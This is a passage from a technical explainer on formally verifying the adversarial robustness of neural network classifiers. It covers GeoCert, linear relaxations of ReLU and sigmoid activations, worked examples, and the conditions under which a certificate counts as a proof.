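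Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, remove that limit with an algorithm called GeoCert. They call each flat side of a piece a facet. Crossing a facet normally switches one neuron on or off. The part of a piece where the assigned label ties with another label also counts as a facet, and it belongs to the decision boundary. The algorithm works as follows:

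1. Compute the distance from $x_0$ to each facet of its own piece, and put the facets in a queue ordered by distance.
2. Take the nearest facet out of the queue.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is $\rho$.
4. Otherwise, cross it. If the piece on the other side is new, add that piece's facets to the queue. Return to step 2.

For $\ell_\infty$, each distance is a linear program like the one above, with the facet's own inequality turned into an equality.

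Stopping at the first decision-boundary facet is safe because the algorithm removes facets from the queue in order of distance. Suppose it has just crossed a facet at distance $d$ and is adding a new one. The straight line from $x_0$ to the nearest point of the new facet must leave the explored pieces through a facet that was already in the queue. That facet was at distance $d$ or more, since the algorithm always takes the nearest. Distance from $x_0$ grows along the line, so the new facet is also at distance $d$ or more.

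The distance to the latest facet taken is therefore a lower bound on $\rho$ at every step, so the user can stop the program early and still have a valid bound. The bound equals $\rho$ when that facet belongs to the decision boundary.

From $x_0 = -0.2$ with $c = 0.4$, where the single-piece program was infeasible, GeoCert first processes the facet $x = 0$, which gives a lower bound of $0.2$ on $\rho$. It then crosses that facet and finds the decision boundary at $x = 0.4$. This boundary is the next facet it processes, so $\rho = 0.6$ exactly.

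### What the search costs

GeoCert can be slow because it has to visit every piece closer than $\rho$. To visit fewer pieces, Jordan and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at a point is $m$, the label can't change within distance $m/L$ of that point. They add $m/L$ to each facet's distance when ordering the queue, which postpones facets where the network is far from changing its label. On a classifier for the ten digits with 40 hidden neurons, and so $2^{40}$ conceivable patterns, this lowered the average number of pieces visited from 90.3 to 27.5.

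They also compared GeoCert with a mixed-integer program, a linear program with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron has one such variable, which selects which of the neuron's two linear pieces applies. On 128 images of the digits 1 and 7, both methods found the same average $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.187 for a network with 40 hidden neurons, but GeoCert took 4.0 seconds per image and the mixed-integer program took 0.7 seconds. A fast method based only on the Lipschitz constant took 0.007 seconds and certified an average distance of 0.132.

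GeoCert's advantage is the lower bound it has when time runs out. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer program found $\rho$ within five minutes. GeoCert had the higher lower bound in all five of the $\ell_2$ (straight-line distance) examples that Jordan and colleagues list, for instance 2.251 against 2.0. Part of the difference arises because they ran the mixed-integer program only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not report a bound between 2 and 4.

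In *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) ran GeoCert on 100 images of 1s and 7s for each of 12 networks. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert solved an average of 3,298 linear programs and took 212 seconds per image. With five such layers it solved only 82 programs, so the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how many programs GeoCert must solve.

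Their own algorithm, LayerCert, first explores the larger pieces created by the first layer alone, and uses later layers to divide them only as needed. The linear programs for these larger pieces have fewer constraints. LayerCert also discards a piece if a quickly computed lower bound shows that no label changes inside it. This reduced the three-layer case to 613 programs and 23 seconds. On networks with three layers of 50 neurons, every method they tested exceeded the 30-minute limit for at least one image.

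*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids linear programs. It extends each facet to an infinite flat surface, whose distance from $x_0$ has a simple formula. The surface contains the facet, so it can't be farther from $x_0$, and the search never skips a piece it should visit. But sometimes only the extended part of a decision boundary is within range. With $c = 0.6$ and $x_0 = 0.1$, the extended boundary is at $x = 0.6$, outside the piece, where the network still outputs A. The algorithm then returns "unknown", even though this network is robust.

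On a network with nine hidden layers of 20 neurons and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, their algorithm took a median of 0.02 seconds, compared with 2.8 for GeoCert. Their algorithm left 12 of 100 images undecided, and GeoCert left 3. On a same-shaped network with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, GeoCert reached the two-minute time limit on 80 of 100 images, and their algorithm reached it on 37.

An attack can visit the pieces in any order and skip some of them. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) solves the single-piece problem on a small number of pieces, which it selects by combining random exploration with local search. The result is again an upper bound on $\rho$.

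### Faster searches for the nearest adversarial example

The mixed-integer version is still used. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to look for formulations that solvers handle faster. One of its test problems is to find the nearest input, in $\ell_1$ distance, that the network gives a chosen wrong label.

Chehade and colleagues reduce the number of 0–1 variables. They write each ReLU neuron as $z = p - q$ with output $p$, where $p$ and $q$ are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. A nonlinear solver first finds an approximate solution with $pq \le 10^{-5}$. They fix a neuron as on if $p$ is clearly positive in that solution, and as off if $q$ is. Only neurons with both values at zero keep a 0–1 variable in the mixed-integer program that follows. This took 1.34 seconds instead of 10.48 on MNIST, and 5.96 instead of 17.47 on CIFAR-10.

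Fixing neurons also restricts the search, but to several linear pieces instead of one. The distance is exact if the nearest adversarial example has the fixed neurons in the same states. Otherwise, any error makes the distance too large. Chehade and colleagues use this distance as the radius of a ball that they treat as free of adversarial examples, so an overestimate could leave one inside the ball. They report gaps from the optimum of 0.004 on MNIST and 0.0009 on CIFAR-10, but small gaps on test cases don't guarantee a small gap on the next input. The full mixed-integer program avoids this problem when the solver runs to completion.

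LEVIS-α and LEVIS-β use nearest adversarial examples to map where a network is safe. LEVIS-α looks for adversarial examples in opposite directions from a centre, moves the centre to their average, and repeats. On a small network for electrical power flow, the final safe ball had a radius three to nine times that of the balls from two baseline methods that kept the original centre. According to the main text, the search converges for any bounded safe region, but the proof in the appendix assumes a convex one, with a note that the search may otherwise oscillate between two parts of the region. LEVIS-β collects many balls instead of one. For the power-flow network it found 52, with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. The small ones lay mostly near the edge of the safe region.

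## Replacing each activation with linear inequalities

Searching one linear piece can miss adversarial examples in the others, so a proof of robustness needs a linear program that covers the whole box. A relaxation provides one by keeping the box and the affine maps unchanged and replacing only the activation equations $h = \sigma(z)$ with linear inequalities.

These inequalities depend on the range of $z$. For example, no straight line lies above ReLU everywhere, because it would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above ReLU for large positive $z$ and at most 0 for large negative $z$. A verifier therefore starts by computing pre-activation bounds, lower and upper limits on the value entering each neuron that hold for every input in the box.

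### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Lin and colleagues compute these bounds with interval arithmetic. Suppose each input $x_i$ of a layer lies between $\underline{x}_i$ and $\overline{x}_i$. A neuron's pre-activation is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

$$\underline{z}_j = b_j + \sum_{W_{ji} > 0} W_{ji}\,\underline{x}_i + \sum_{W_{ji} < 0} W_{ji}\,\overline{x}_i.$$

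Swapping the limits gives the upper bound $\overline{z}_j$. ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease, so the neuron's output lies between $\sigma(\underline{z}_j)$ and $\sigma(\overline{z}_j)$. These output intervals are the input intervals of the next layer.

For the small network on $[-1, 1]$, the pre-activation $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $x - 0.5$ lies in $[-1.5, 0.5]$, so $h_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.5. The margin is $c - h_1 + 2h_2$. Intervals alone give it a lower bound of $c - 1$, but its true minimum is $c - 0.5$.

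The bound is too low because it combines $h_1 = 1$ with $h_2 = 0$. The first neuron outputs 1 only at $x = 1$, where the second outputs 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, although both come from the same $x$.

Interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer's pre-activations because the coordinates of a box are independent. The errors begin in the second layer. If a second-layer neuron received $h_1 - h_2$, its true range would be $[0, 0.5]$, but interval arithmetic would give $[-0.5, 1]$.

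Intervals alone can prove the network robust, without a linear program, if the lowest possible score of the assigned label is above the highest possible score of every other label. Lin and colleagues tested this shortcut separately on a digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.2 in a 5 × 5 corner block. It settled 83.88% of the images, and the full linear program settled 87.90%.

### The triangle relaxation of ReLU

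A ReLU neuron is unstable if $\underline{z} < 0 < \overline{z}$, so that some inputs in the box might switch it on and others might switch it off. Two inequalities follow directly from $h = \max(0, z)$: $h$ is at least 0 and at least $z$. The third comes from convexity. The graph of a convex function lies below the straight line between any two of its points, so ReLU lies below the line from $(\underline{z}, 0)$ to $(\overline{z}, \overline{z})$. Together:

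$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{\overline{z}}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}\,(z - \underline{z}).$$

The points that satisfy all three inequalities form a triangle with corners $(\underline{z}, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(\overline{z}, \overline{z})$. Salman and colleagues credit this relaxation to Ehlers, who proposed it in 2017, and point out that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter. All three corners lie on the ReLU graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must also contain the whole triangle. This argument covers only one neuron at a time and doesn't determine the best convex relaxation of a whole network.

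The triangle has area $\tfrac12 |\underline{z}|\,\overline{z}$, so narrower pre-activation bounds make the relaxation tighter. One way to narrow them is to minimise and maximise each pre-activation with linear programs over the earlier layers. For the hypothetical neuron that receives $h_1 - h_2$, this gives bounds of $[-0.25, 0.75]$ instead of $[-0.5, 1]$. But it takes two linear programs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

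A stable neuron is either on or off throughout the box. If $\underline{z} \ge 0$, it is on and $h = z$. If $\overline{z} \le 0$, it is off and $h = 0$. Both equations are linear, so the linear program includes them exactly and doesn't need the triangle. If every neuron is stable, the box lies inside one linear piece of the network, and the relaxation is the exact problem.

Convolutional layers are affine, so they need no relaxation either. Max pooling does need one, because it outputs the largest of several values $z_k$. This output is at least every $z_k$ and at most $\sum_k (z_k - \underline{z}_k) + \max_k \underline{z}_k$, where $\underline{z}_k$ is the lower bound on $z_k$. The upper bound holds because the largest value equals its own lower bound, which is at most $\max_k \underline{z}_k$, plus one term of the sum, and none of the other terms is negative.

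### The assembled program

For each competing label $j$, the relaxed problem is

$$\text{minimise } s_\ell - s_j \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$\|x^{(0)} - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)} \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

$$\text{the linear inequalities for } \bigl(z_i^{(l)}, x_i^{(l+1)}\bigr) \quad \text{for every neuron } i \text{ of every hidden layer } l.$$

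The linear program for a network with $n$ inputs and $N$ hidden neurons has $n + 2N$ variables, one for each input and two for each hidden neuron (its pre-activation and its output). The box adds $2n$ inequalities, and the affine maps add $N$ equalities. Each unstable ReLU neuron adds three inequalities, and each stable one adds an equality. In the method of Lin and colleagues, each sigmoid neuron adds four inequalities, so a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 sigmoid neurons gives a program with 6,784 variables, 3,000 equalities and 13,568 inequalities. Only the objective changes from one competing label to the next.

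For the small network, substituting out the pre-activations leaves three variables:

$$\text{minimise } c - h_1 + 2h_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

$$h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \ge x, \quad h_1 \le \tfrac12(x + 1),$$

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge x - 0.5, \quad h_2 \le \tfrac14(x + 1).$$

The margin is lowest when $h_1$ is as large as possible and $h_2$ is as small as possible, so $h_1 = \tfrac12(x+1)$ and $h_2$ is the larger of 0 and $x - 0.5$. Up to $x = 0.5$, the margin is $c - \tfrac12(x+1)$, which falls as $x$ grows. After that, the margin rises because $2h_2$ grows faster than $h_1$. The minimum is therefore $c - 0.75$, at $x = 0.5$, $h_1 = 0.75$ and $h_2 = 0$.

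The linear program thus closes half the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum. It still overestimates $h_1$, which is 0.5 at this input, but unlike intervals, it does not combine values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from opposite ends of the box. With $c = 0.8$, intervals give a bound of $-0.2$ and the linear program gives $0.05$, so only the linear program proves robustness.

The loss of precision depends on the radius $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5, the second neuron is off throughout the box, and the linear program gives the exact minimum, $c - \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 1, the program's minimum is $c - \tfrac12(0.5 + \varepsilon)$. With $c = 0.6$, the linear program certifies every radius below 0.7, while intervals certify every radius below 0.6. In fact, no perturbation of any size changes the classification.

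### Why the minimum is a lower bound

For any input in the box, the values from the forward pass satisfy the box constraint and the affine equalities, because the relaxation leaves both unchanged. The activation inequalities still have to be checked, one layer at a time.

1. Suppose the values entering a layer lie within their computed intervals. This is true of the first layer, where the intervals are the box itself.
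2. By the interval formula, each pre-activation $z$ in the layer then lies between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$.
3. The inequalities for a neuron hold for every $z$ between these bounds when $h = \sigma(z)$, so the true pair $(z, h)$ satisfies them.
4. The output $h$ lies between $\sigma(\underline{z})$ and $\sigma(\overline{z})$, so step 1 holds for the next layer.

Every true forward pass is therefore a feasible point of the linear program, with the same margin as in the real network. Because the program may also include other points, its minimum $p_r^*$ can't be higher than the true minimum $p^*$. So $p_r^* \le p^*$, and a positive $p_r^*$ proves robustness.

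The argument holds only if the pre-activation bounds are correct. Suppose a bug sets the upper bound of the small network's first neuron to 0.2 instead of 1. The line above ReLU becomes $h_1 \le \tfrac16(x+1)$, which contradicts $h_1 \ge x$ whenever $x$ is above 0.2. The linear program then excludes those inputs and returns $c - 0.2$. With $c = 0.4$ this would certify the box, even though every input between 0.4 and 0.6 is an adversarial example.

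### Enclosing the sigmoid

The sigmoid has no linear pieces, so every sigmoid neuron needs a relaxation. Lin and colleagues start with the tangent at the midpoint $\xi$ of the interval $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$, and write the sigmoid as this tangent plus a remainder:

$$\sigma(z) = p(z) + r(z), \qquad p(z) = \sigma(\xi) + \sigma'(\xi)(z - \xi).$$

If the remainder stays between $\underline{r}$ and $\overline{r}$ on the interval, the sigmoid lies between two parallel lines. The output interval gives two more inequalities, which will be called the output limits here:

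$$p(z) + \underline{r} \le h \le p(z) + \overline{r}, \qquad \sigma(\underline{z}) \le h \le \sigma(\overline{z}).$$

They bound the remainder by interval evaluation, which is safe but can overestimate its range. The exact range is easy to compute, because the slope of $r$ is $\sigma'(z) - \sigma'(\xi)$, which is zero only at $\xi$ and $-\xi$. The maximum and minimum of $r$ over the interval therefore each occur at one of these two points or at an end of the interval.

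On $[-2, 2]$, the midpoint is 0 and the tangent there is $0.5 + 0.25z$. Because the sigmoid is steepest at 0, the remainder decreases throughout the interval, from $0.119$ at $z = -2$ to $-0.119$ at $z = 2$. The sigmoid therefore lies within $0.5 + 0.25z \pm 0.119$, and the output limits restrict this band to values between 0.119 and 0.881. The resulting region is a parallelogram that is 0.238 high in the middle and narrows to the sigmoid's exact value at each end.

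Other verifiers combine tangents with chords, where a chord is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. On $[0, 4]$ the sigmoid bends downwards, so it lies above its chord and below each of its tangents. The chord is $0.5 + 0.120z$, while the lower line of Lin and colleagues is $0.5 + 0.105z$, so the chord is the tighter lower bound everywhere except at $z = 0$, where the two lines meet. When the interval is entirely negative, the sigmoid bends upwards, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

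A verifier still has to choose where the tangent touches the curve. One criterion is to minimize the area between the line and the sigmoid. The area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the tangent at the midpoint minimizes this area on a one-sided interval such as $[0, 4]$.

On an interval like $[-2, 2]$, the chord crosses the sigmoid, so it can't serve as either bound. The smallest area comes from an upper line of about $0.527 + 0.204z$, which passes through the left end of the graph and touches the curve farther right, and its mirror image below, about $0.473 + 0.204z$. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the tangent at the right end as the upper line and the tangent at the left end as the lower line. These lines leave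 a much larger area, but they preserve the range of the output, because the upper line never exceeds $\sigma(2)$ and the lower line never falls below $\sigma(-2)$.

The tightest convex region containing the sigmoid on this interval has curved sides, which partly follow the sigmoid. A linear program can only approximate this region, using several tangent lines as constraints.

### The tightest neuron does not always give the best bound

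If one enclosure lies inside another for every neuron, the inner one can't give a lower minimum, because the linear program minimizes over a subset of the same points. But the regions enclosed by the smallest-area lines and by the endpoint tangents overlap, and neither contains the other. Their areas therefore don't determine which pair gives the higher minimum for the network.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has two inputs, each in $[-1, 1]$, and two sigmoid neurons. The smallest-area lines bound the margin to $[-0.079, 6.073]$, which is inconclusive. The endpoint tangents bound it to $[0.177, 5.817]$, which proves robustness, and a mixture of the two gives $[0.307, 5.693]$.

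A margin of $7\sigma(x_1 + x_2) - \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$ reproduces these ranges except for small differences, presumably from rounding. Both pre-activations lie in $[-2, 2]$. The true minimum is $0.334$, at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, where the first neuron's pre-activation is $-2$ and the second's is $0$.

The first neuron has a weight of 7, so its lower line needs to be accurate at $-2$. The endpoint tangent is exact there, while the smallest-area line is about 0.055 too low, which reduces the margin by 0.39. The second neuron needs an upper line that is accurate at 0, where the smallest-area line is 0.027 too high, compared to 0.171 for the endpoint tangent. So the best choice is an endpoint tangent for the first neuron and a smallest-area line for the second.

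Computing the same minimum with the enclosure of Lin and colleagues, and with unrounded coefficients throughout, gives:

| Enclosure on $[-2, 2]$ | Area | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, parallel lines only | 0.95 | −1.454 |
| Lin and colleagues, with output limits | 0.73 | −0.023 |
| Smallest-area lines | 0.22 | −0.075 |
| Endpoint tangents | 1.37 | 0.164 |
| Best mixture of lines | – | 0.307 |
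| True sigmoid | 0 | 0.334 |

The enclosure with the largest area gives the best bound of any single rule. The output limits raise Lin and colleagues' bound by more than 1.4, and adding them to the smallest-area lines would raise the bound from those lines from $-0.075$ to about 0.25.

A linear program can use several lines for each neuron at once. If it includes both smallest-area lines and both endpoint tangents for each neuron, its minimum is 0.307, the same as the best mixture. Choosing between lines only matters for verifiers that allow one upper and one lower line per neuron so that they can pass bounds through the layers without an LP solver.

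Zhang and colleagues use only two lines because the number of constraints can grow exponentially when a verifier propagates several pieces from layer to layer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) add in *DualApp* that piecewise approximations lead to an NP-complete problem. This applies when the pieces each cover a different part of the interval, since the solver may have to choose between them. Lines that all hold on the whole interval don't require that choice, so each one only adds an inequality to the linear program.

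### A comparison on 20 networks

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of enclosing the sigmoid on 20 networks, with 100 random images for each. One was the enclosure of Lin and colleagues. The other two came from the verifiers VeriNet, which minimises the area, and DeepCert, which chooses lines according to the slopes at the ends of the interval. For each network they computed the average certified radius, using binary search. Four of the networks show the spread:

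| Network | DeepCert | VeriNet | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 50 neurons | 0.0076 | 0.0077 | 0.0065 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 neurons | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 8-layer convolutional | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-layer convolutional | 0.0312 | 0.0313 | 0.0311 |

Lin and colleagues' enclosure had the smallest average radius on all 20 networks. VeriNet's had the largest on 13 and DeepCert's on the other 7, so neither criterion was best on every network.

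This is good evidence against the midpoint tangent as a general rule, but it probably understates how well the method of Lin and colleagues performs. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented all three enclosures in a program that propagates one upper and one lower line per neuron, and they describe no step that solves a linear program. Without such a step, the output limits would have no effect, and in the two-input example those limits account for the difference between $-1.454$ and $-0.023$.

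Under mild conditions, propagating lines gives the same bound as solving a linear program with the same two lines per neuron, according to Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. But Lin and colleagues' program has four inequalities per neuron, so this equivalence doesn't cover it.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the pre-activation intervals inside two networks, one where VeriNet certified the larger radius and one where DeepCert did. In both, the verifier with the larger radius mostly had narrower intervals in the later layers. A loose line in an early layer widens the intervals after it, which leads to looser lines in those layers. This observation motivated their own endpoint rule, which never widens a neuron's output range.

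The rule had the largest average radius on all 11 convolutional networks. On the eight-layer MNIST network, for example, its average radius was 0.1191, compared with 0.0882 for VeriNet. On the nine fully connected networks, its average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than those of VeriNet and DeepCert, and on two of these, both trained on CIFAR-10, it was slightly smaller than even that of the enclosure of Lin and colleagues.

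Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule gives the narrowest possible range for each score when all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input has first-layer weights of a single sign. Every neuron then reaches its lowest value at the same corner of the box, where all the lower lines are exact. For the same reason, plain interval arithmetic is exact for each score in such a network, so the theorem covers a rather easy case. These networks are also weak classifiers, with only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

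### Enclosures with adjustable slopes

The pre-activation interval can make a line looser than necessary. Suppose a verifier can only prove that $z$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, but its true range is $[-1, 1]$. The endpoint rule uses the tangent at 2, which has height 0.671 at $z = 0$. The tangent at 1 also lies above the sigmoid on all of $[-2, 2]$, so it is also a valid upper bound, and its height at $z = 0$ is only 0.534.

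Wu and colleagues use this by estimating the true range from inside, either by running sample inputs or by gradient descent, and choosing lines that are tight on that estimate. The lines must still be valid on the wider interval, so a poor estimate can loosen the bound but cannot make it unsound. On 84 networks, this improved verification results by up to 71% over earlier enclosures.

Instead of fixing the lines in advance, a verifier can treat their slopes as variables and adjust them to raise the final bound. In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025) derive a formula for this. The sigmoid has slope $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and $\tfrac14$, at the two points $t$ and $-t$, where

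$$t = \cosh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha} - 1\right).$$

The upper line touches the curve at $t$, so its equation is $\alpha z + \sigma(t) - \alpha t$. The lower line touches at $-t$. On $[-2, 2]$, the useful slopes run from 0.105, the slope of the endpoint tangents in the two-input example, to 0.204, the slope of the smallest-area lines. Gradient steps can adjust the slope of each neuron's lines within this range to get the best bound for the network.

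Chevalier and colleagues compared their method with α-CROWN, an established verifier that also adjusts slopes by gradient steps. They used random, untrained networks with four sigmoid layers and computed a lower bound on the sum of the outputs. In one experiment, their bound was higher in all ten networks with 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, though never by much more than 1%. In networks with 5 neurons per layer, it was lower in four cases out of five, by up to 32%. They attribute this to starting from plain interval bounds for the pre-activations, while α-CROWN computed narrower ones. But their method was 8 to 360 times faster.

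Kern and colleagues use a procedure that works for other activations too. They fix any slope $m$ and shift the line up until it clears the curve:

$$\text{upper line} = mz + \max_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \bigl(\sigma(z) - mz\bigr).$$

The line is valid for every $m$, so gradient steps on the slope cannot make the bound unsound. For the sigmoid, the maximum lies at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve has slope $m$, so the verifier compares at most four values. Some activations, such as GELU, which many language models use, have no formula for these points. For these activations, the verifier first encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions and computes the shifts from those functions.

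The parallel lines of Lin and colleagues are a special case in which $m$ is fixed at the slope of the midpoint tangent, which is 0.25 on $[-2, 2]$. Kern and colleagues prove that for any line with a slope outside the useful range, some line with a slope inside the range is at least as tight everywhere. For example, the smallest-area line, with slope 0.204, lies below the upper line of Lin and colleagues at every point except $z = -2$, where they meet.

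Kern and colleagues tested their method on 100 digit images with a sigmoid network of six 500-neuron layers, at a radius of 8/255. Before adjusting slopes, their method certified 29 images and α-CROWN certified 27. After 20 gradient steps for each bound, both certified 33. The gradient steps thus mattered more than the initial lines, but they raised α-CROWN's total time from 16 seconds to 53 minutes.

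The difference was larger for activations that α-CROWN has to break down into simpler functions. On a convolutional digit classifier with the activation $z\tanh(z)$, the shifting method certified 86 of 100 images and α-CROWN certified 9. An attack found no adversarial example for 95 of the 100 images, so the shifting method could have certified at most 9 more.

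## What the answer of the linear program proves

The relaxed linear program returns a minimum margin and a point that attains it, which includes an input in the box. In the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, called RobustVerifier, these lead to one of three outcomes:

- The minimum is positive for every competing label. The true margins can't be lower, so the network is robust.
- Some minimum is zero or negative, and the real network gives the solver's input a different label. That input is an adversarial example, so the network is not robust.
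- Some minimum is zero or negative, but the real network still gives the solver's input the assigned label. This decides nothing.

The small network on $[-1, 1]$ produces all three, depending on $c$:

| $c$ | LP minimum | Solver's input | True margin there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | robust |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | undecided |
| 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.5 | −0.1 | not robust |

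In every row, the solver's point has $h_1 = 0.75$, while a forward pass at the same input gives $0.5$. When $c = 0.6$, this difference makes a correctly classified input look misclassified. Such a solution is called a spurious point.

A certificate is only reliable if every constraint in the linear program is correct, whereas an adversarial example can be checked by running the network on it. A verifier that runs this check can't report a false adversarial example, even if the rest of its code has bugs. The check should compare the scores of all the labels, because the network may give a third label to an input found while minimising the margin over one competing label.

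*Efficient Robustness Verification of the Deep Neural Networks for Smart IoT Devices* (2022) describes a later LP-based tool, WiNR, that also generates adversarial examples when a proof fails. Its average false-positive probability is 6.28%, which presumably refers to robust cases that it reports as not robust. Running each generated example through the network would show whether it changes the classification, and if it doesn't, the case could be reported as undecided.

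### What an undecided answer leaves open

With $c = 0.6$, no input at any distance has label B, so the certified radius is limited to 0.7 only because the relaxation is loose.

A network can have an adversarial example even when the point returned by the linear program is spurious. Suppose we change score A to $0.55 + 0.8h_2$. The linear program again returns $x = 0.5$, now with a minimum of $-0.2$, and the true margin there is $0.05$. But the true margin is smallest at $x = 1$, where score A is $0.95$ and score B is $1$, so $x = 1$ is an adversarial example.

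A spurious point can still be a good place to start an attack. In this modified network, the true margin keeps falling from $x = 0.5$ to $x = 1$, so PGD started at the spurious point would find the adversarial example.

With more than two labels, an undecided answer can still rule out some of them. If the minimum is positive for eight of a digit classifier's nine competing labels, no allowed change can produce any of those eight, and only the ninth remains to be ruled out.

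### Conditions for a certificate

A positive answer is a proof only if all of these hold:

- The region in the linear program contains every allowed change.
- The pre-activation bounds are valid for the whole region.
- The linear inequalities for each activation contain its true values on the whole interval between those bounds.
- The verifier minimises the margin over each competing label separately, and every minimum is positive.

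The solver's arithmetic also has to be accurate enough, which is a separate problem.

The first condition fails when someone can change the input in ways that the region leaves out. With $c = 0.4$ and a radius of 0.3, the linear program correctly returns $0.1$. If inputs can move by 0.5, the certificate remains true but doesn't cover $x = 0.5$, which the network labels B. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it can turn individual pixels from black to white, which puts the shifted image far outside a small box. A region that is larger than necessary still covers every possible change, and its only drawback is that it can make the proof harder to obtain.

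The third condition fails if, for example, a verifier wrongly treats the small network's first neuron as off throughout the box and sets $h_1 = 0$, which is true only for $x \le 0$. The minimum then becomes $c$, so the verifier certifies the network for every positive $c$, including $0.4$.

A misprint in Lin and colleagues' paper would break this condition too. They give the tangent to the sigmoid correctly for one neuron, but put a minus sign before the slope in the version for a whole layer. On $[-2, 2]$, the resulting constraints would force the neuron's output to be 0.119 at $z = 2$, where the sigmoid is 0.881. The linear program would then exclude real forward passes, and its minimum would no longer be a reliable lower bound for the real network.

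### Pre-activation bounds from random samples

Proving tight pre-activation bounds takes a lot of computation. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate them instead. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the box and records the lowest and highest pre-activation of each neuron. It then uses these values as bounds in an existing verifier that passes linear inequalities through the layers.

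The sampled range always lies inside the true range, which makes the relaxation tighter but can also exclude values that the network actually produces. Suppose $c = 0.4$ and we draw ten random inputs from $[-1, 1]$. With probability $0.7^{10}$, about 3%, all ten are below $0.4$. If the highest is $0.3$, the linear program excludes all the misclassified inputs, just as it did with the faulty bound of 0.2, and certifies a network that is not robust.

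Marzari and colleagues work through an example with two inputs and two hidden layers, where the true minimum output is $-33$. CROWN, an established propagation method, gives a lower bound of $-42$. With bounds from 10,000 samples, the same method gives $-34.4$. This is much closer and still below the true minimum, but the calculation does not guarantee that a result based on samples will be below the true minimum.

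They offer two probabilistic guarantees instead of a proof. Under the weaker one, with enough samples, the final bound holds for at least a fraction $R$ of the inputs in the box (for instance 99.9%) with a chosen confidence (for instance 99%).

The formula for the number of samples seems to be wrong in their preprint. It gives the probability that the range of $n$ samples covers a fraction $R$ of the inputs as $1 - R^n$. With $n = 1$ the range is a single point, which normally covers nothing, but the formula gives $1 - R$. It is the right formula for a bound on one side only. For a range with two ends, the standard result is

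$$1 - nR^{n-1} + (n-1)R^n.$$

For one neuron with $R = 0.999$ and 99% confidence, this requires about 6,600 samples instead of 4,603. That is easy enough to fix.

A more serious limitation is that adversarial examples may all lie in the remaining 0.1%. For example, a first-layer neuron might add up 784 pixels with equal weights of 1, where each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Its pre-activation can change by up to $784\varepsilon$ if all pixels move in the same direction. For random changes, the standard deviation is only about $16\varepsilon$, because most of them cancel out. The largest change in 10,000 samples would be around $62\varepsilon$, or 8% of the true limit. The sampled range would therefore cover nearly all random inputs but miss the corners of the box, where attacks often end up.

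The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every input in the box. Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range by a correction that depends on the gaps between its most extreme samples. If each end of each range is wrong with probability at most $p$, then all ranges in a network with $m$ neurons are correct with probability at least $1 - 2mp$. For this bound to give 99% confidence with 1,000 neurons, $p$ must be at most 0.000005.

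The correction comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It assumes that the sampled values near each end follow a particular limiting distribution, which holds only approximately for a finite number of samples. With 784 inputs, the samples may be far from the region where this approximation is good. Also, because the network either has an adversarial example in the box or does not, the 99% describes only the sampling procedure.

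The radii reported for PT-LiRPA are up to 3.62 times as large as those of worst-case verifiers, but the two kinds of radius have different meanings. Marzari and colleagues describe the method as a complement to formal verification for cases where exact methods fail to finish, which seems the right use for it. Wu and colleagues also sample the network, but only to choose between lines that are valid on the full interval, so their result is still a proof.

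### One minimum for each competing label

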